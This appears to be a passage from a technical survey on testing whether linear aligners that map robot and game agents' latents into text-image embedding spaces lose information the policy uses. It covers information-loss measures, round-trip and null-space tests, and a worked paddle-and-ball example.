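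The group also trained small decoders to recover the scene from different vectors. The overlap between predicted and true occupied space was 25.5% from the general encoder's pooled features and 34.8% from the policy's predicted latent, even though the encoder had the real future frame and the policy had to predict it. The error in the robot's own motion was 17.9 cm for the encoder and 4.4 cm for the policy. Part of that difference is expected because a single frame can hardly show motion, and an encoder given four frames had an error of 4.7 cm.

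### A linear map trained for control

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses information about the robot to shape the linear map. Its world model, TC-WM, projects frozen DINOv2 features linearly into a smaller latent and predicts how that latent changes with the robot's actions. A contrastive loss ties part of the latent to the robot's proprioception (its joint and gripper readings). Another loss requires the latent to reconstruct the DINOv2 features.

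On robot-arm tasks, a random projection of the features worked poorly, so reducing the number of dimensions is not enough. A learned linear projection balanced planning success and reconstruction better than more complex ones did. In the most relevant test, removing the losses that involve proprioception left the reconstructed pictures almost as good, but the robot succeeded less often. An aligner with a high R² could fail in the same way.

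The evidence that the map extracts the robot's state from the images is less convincing. As described, the method feeds proprioceptive readings into the projection alongside the DINOv2 features, so finding them in the latent is not surprising. A linear probe on the part of the latent tied to proprioception reached an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.53 after training without the contrastive loss. The other part, with three times as many dimensions, reached 0.68, so training evidently did not concentrate the physical state in the intended part. The borrowed space is also purely visual, so the study shows how to choose a linear map for control but does not test whether words can query the result.

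### Measuring the loss directly

None of these studies measures what an aligner removes from an agent's latents. Measuring this requires a recorded run that includes the latents z, the mapped latents y = Wz + b, and the agent's actions a.

The simplest test is to predict the action from z and from y. If H(a | y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once y is known, the loss of information is

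I(a; z) − I(a; y) = H(a | y) − H(a | z)

This is never negative, because y is computed from z. If the policy chooses its action from z alone, its output probabilities give H(a | z), so only the other term needs a trained classifier. The classifier should be flexible, since a weak one would exaggerate the loss, and it should be tested on whole episodes held out from training.

Predicting the action from y might succeed through a correlated feature that the policy ignores. A round trip tests the policy directly: one maps z into the text-image space, maps it back with a second regression, runs the policy on the result, and counts how often it still picks the same action. The earlier check on classifiers showed that a round trip can degrade a model's predictions even when no concept has been edited. As a control, one can use principal components to compress z to the same number of dimensions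 as the text-image space, then restore it. If this changes the actions just as often, the effect is not specific to the text-image space.

There is also a way to change only what the map discards. Given two latents z₁ and z₂, one can build

z̃ = z₁ + (I − W⁺W)(z₂ − z₁)

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Then Wz̃ = Wz₁, so every phrase gets the same score for z̃ as for z₁. If the policy nevertheless acts differently, it uses something that no phrase can detect. The edited latent may be unlike any that the agent would produce, so the edit should be compared with random ones of the same size. For a latent of 288 numbers mapped to 512, W may discard no direction completely. One would then have to edit the directions that it shrinks most, which changes the scores slightly.

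A search for real examples avoids artificial latents. One looks for pairs of recorded states with nearly equal scores on the whole concept list in which the policy confidently chooses different actions. This resembles Tong and colleagues' search for blind pairs, with the agent's choice in place of DINOv2. Each pair found can then be traced to its cause by embedding the two frames with CLIP:

- If CLIP's embeddings are almost the same, the target space does not represent the distinction clearly.
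- If they differ clearly, the map has dropped it, or the latents never encoded it in a linear form.
- If the frames are identical and only the agent's memory differs, no target based on single frames could have separated them.

### A small numerical case

Suppose a paddle has to catch a ball. The latent is (p, m), where p is +1 if the ball is to the right of the paddle and −1 if it is to the left, and m is +1 if the ball is moving right and −1 if it is moving left. For both p and m, the two values are equally common. They agree in 80% of frames, so their correlation is 0.6. The policy moves the paddle right when p + 2m is positive, so the paddle always moves in the same direction as the ball.

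A single frame shows only the position p, so let its embedding be p·q for a fixed unit vector q. The aligner predicts this embedding exactly, with an R² of 1. The latent is enough to predict every action, but the best guess from the mapped latent is that the paddle moves towards the ball, which is right 80% of the time. The action carries 1 bit of information and p supplies only 0.28 bits of it, so the map loses 72% of the information about the action, while accuracy falls by 20 percentage points.

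The round trip gives the same figure. The return regression restores p and estimates m as 0.6p, so the policy computes p + 1.2p = 2.2p and its action depends only on position. It picks the original action in 80% of frames, exactly those in which position and motion agree. A search for frames with matched scores would quickly find (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have the same score for every phrase but lead to opposite actions.

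Now suppose the target is a video embedding that encodes motion weakly, p·q + 0.1·m·r, where r is a unit vector at right angles to q. R² is again 1. This time a classifier can recover every action from the mapped latent, and the return map can restore the latent exactly by multiplying the weak part by ten. But if the phrase "a ball moving right" has a dot product of 0.3 with both q and r, its score is 0.3p + 0.03m. A ball on the right moving left scores 0.27, and a ball on the left moving right scores −0.27, so the score depends mostly on position.

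| Test | Single-frame target | Video target |
|---|---|---|
| Action predicted from the latent | 100% | 100% |
| Action predicted from the mapped latent | 80% | 100% |
| Same action after the round trip | 80% | 100% |
| Action predicted from the phrase's score, best threshold | 80% | 90% |

The prediction test should also use the concept scores as input because, as the last row shows, information can survive the map in a form that hardly affects the chosen phrases' scores. Subtracting the score of a phrase that responds only to position would isolate the motion in this example, but with real data the aligner's error could easily hide the remaining difference of 0.03 either way.

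An average over all frames can also hide serious failures. In the navigation study, success rates varied by less than three percentage points between versions whose collision rates ranged from 13% to 22%. Studies should therefore report agreement between actions separately for frames where a wrong action could lead to failure, such as those just before the ball reaches the paddle.

### Which tests have been run on agents

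Apparently nobody has published any of these tests for an aligner that maps an agent's latents into a text-image space. Researchers have run the round-trip test on image classifiers, and Tong and colleagues' search compares two image encoders. The probes of IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3 predict game variables or physical states rather than actions.

In the closest experiment on an agent, Chen and colleagues tested whether RepresentNav uses its predicted latents. For 200 observations, they replaced the inputs that carry these latents with the corresponding inputs from another scene and left the images and instructions unchanged. They compared two versions of the policy. One was first trained to act through its predictions alone, without direct access to the images, and the other had access to both the predictions and the images from the start.

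| Measure | Trained first through predictions | Access to both from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied space recovered from the latent (overlap, %) | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Average shift of the path after the swap (cm) | 4.95 | 1.38 |
| Cases with a clear change in the first step (%) | 27 | 0 |

The decoders recovered the surrounding space about equally well from both versions, but the swap moved one version's path more than three times as far as the other's. A probe or an aligner could therefore give similar readings for two policies that rely on these latents to very different degrees. The observations came from the training data and the robot did not follow the altered paths, so the experiment measures the policy's sensitivity to the latents, not their effect on collisions.
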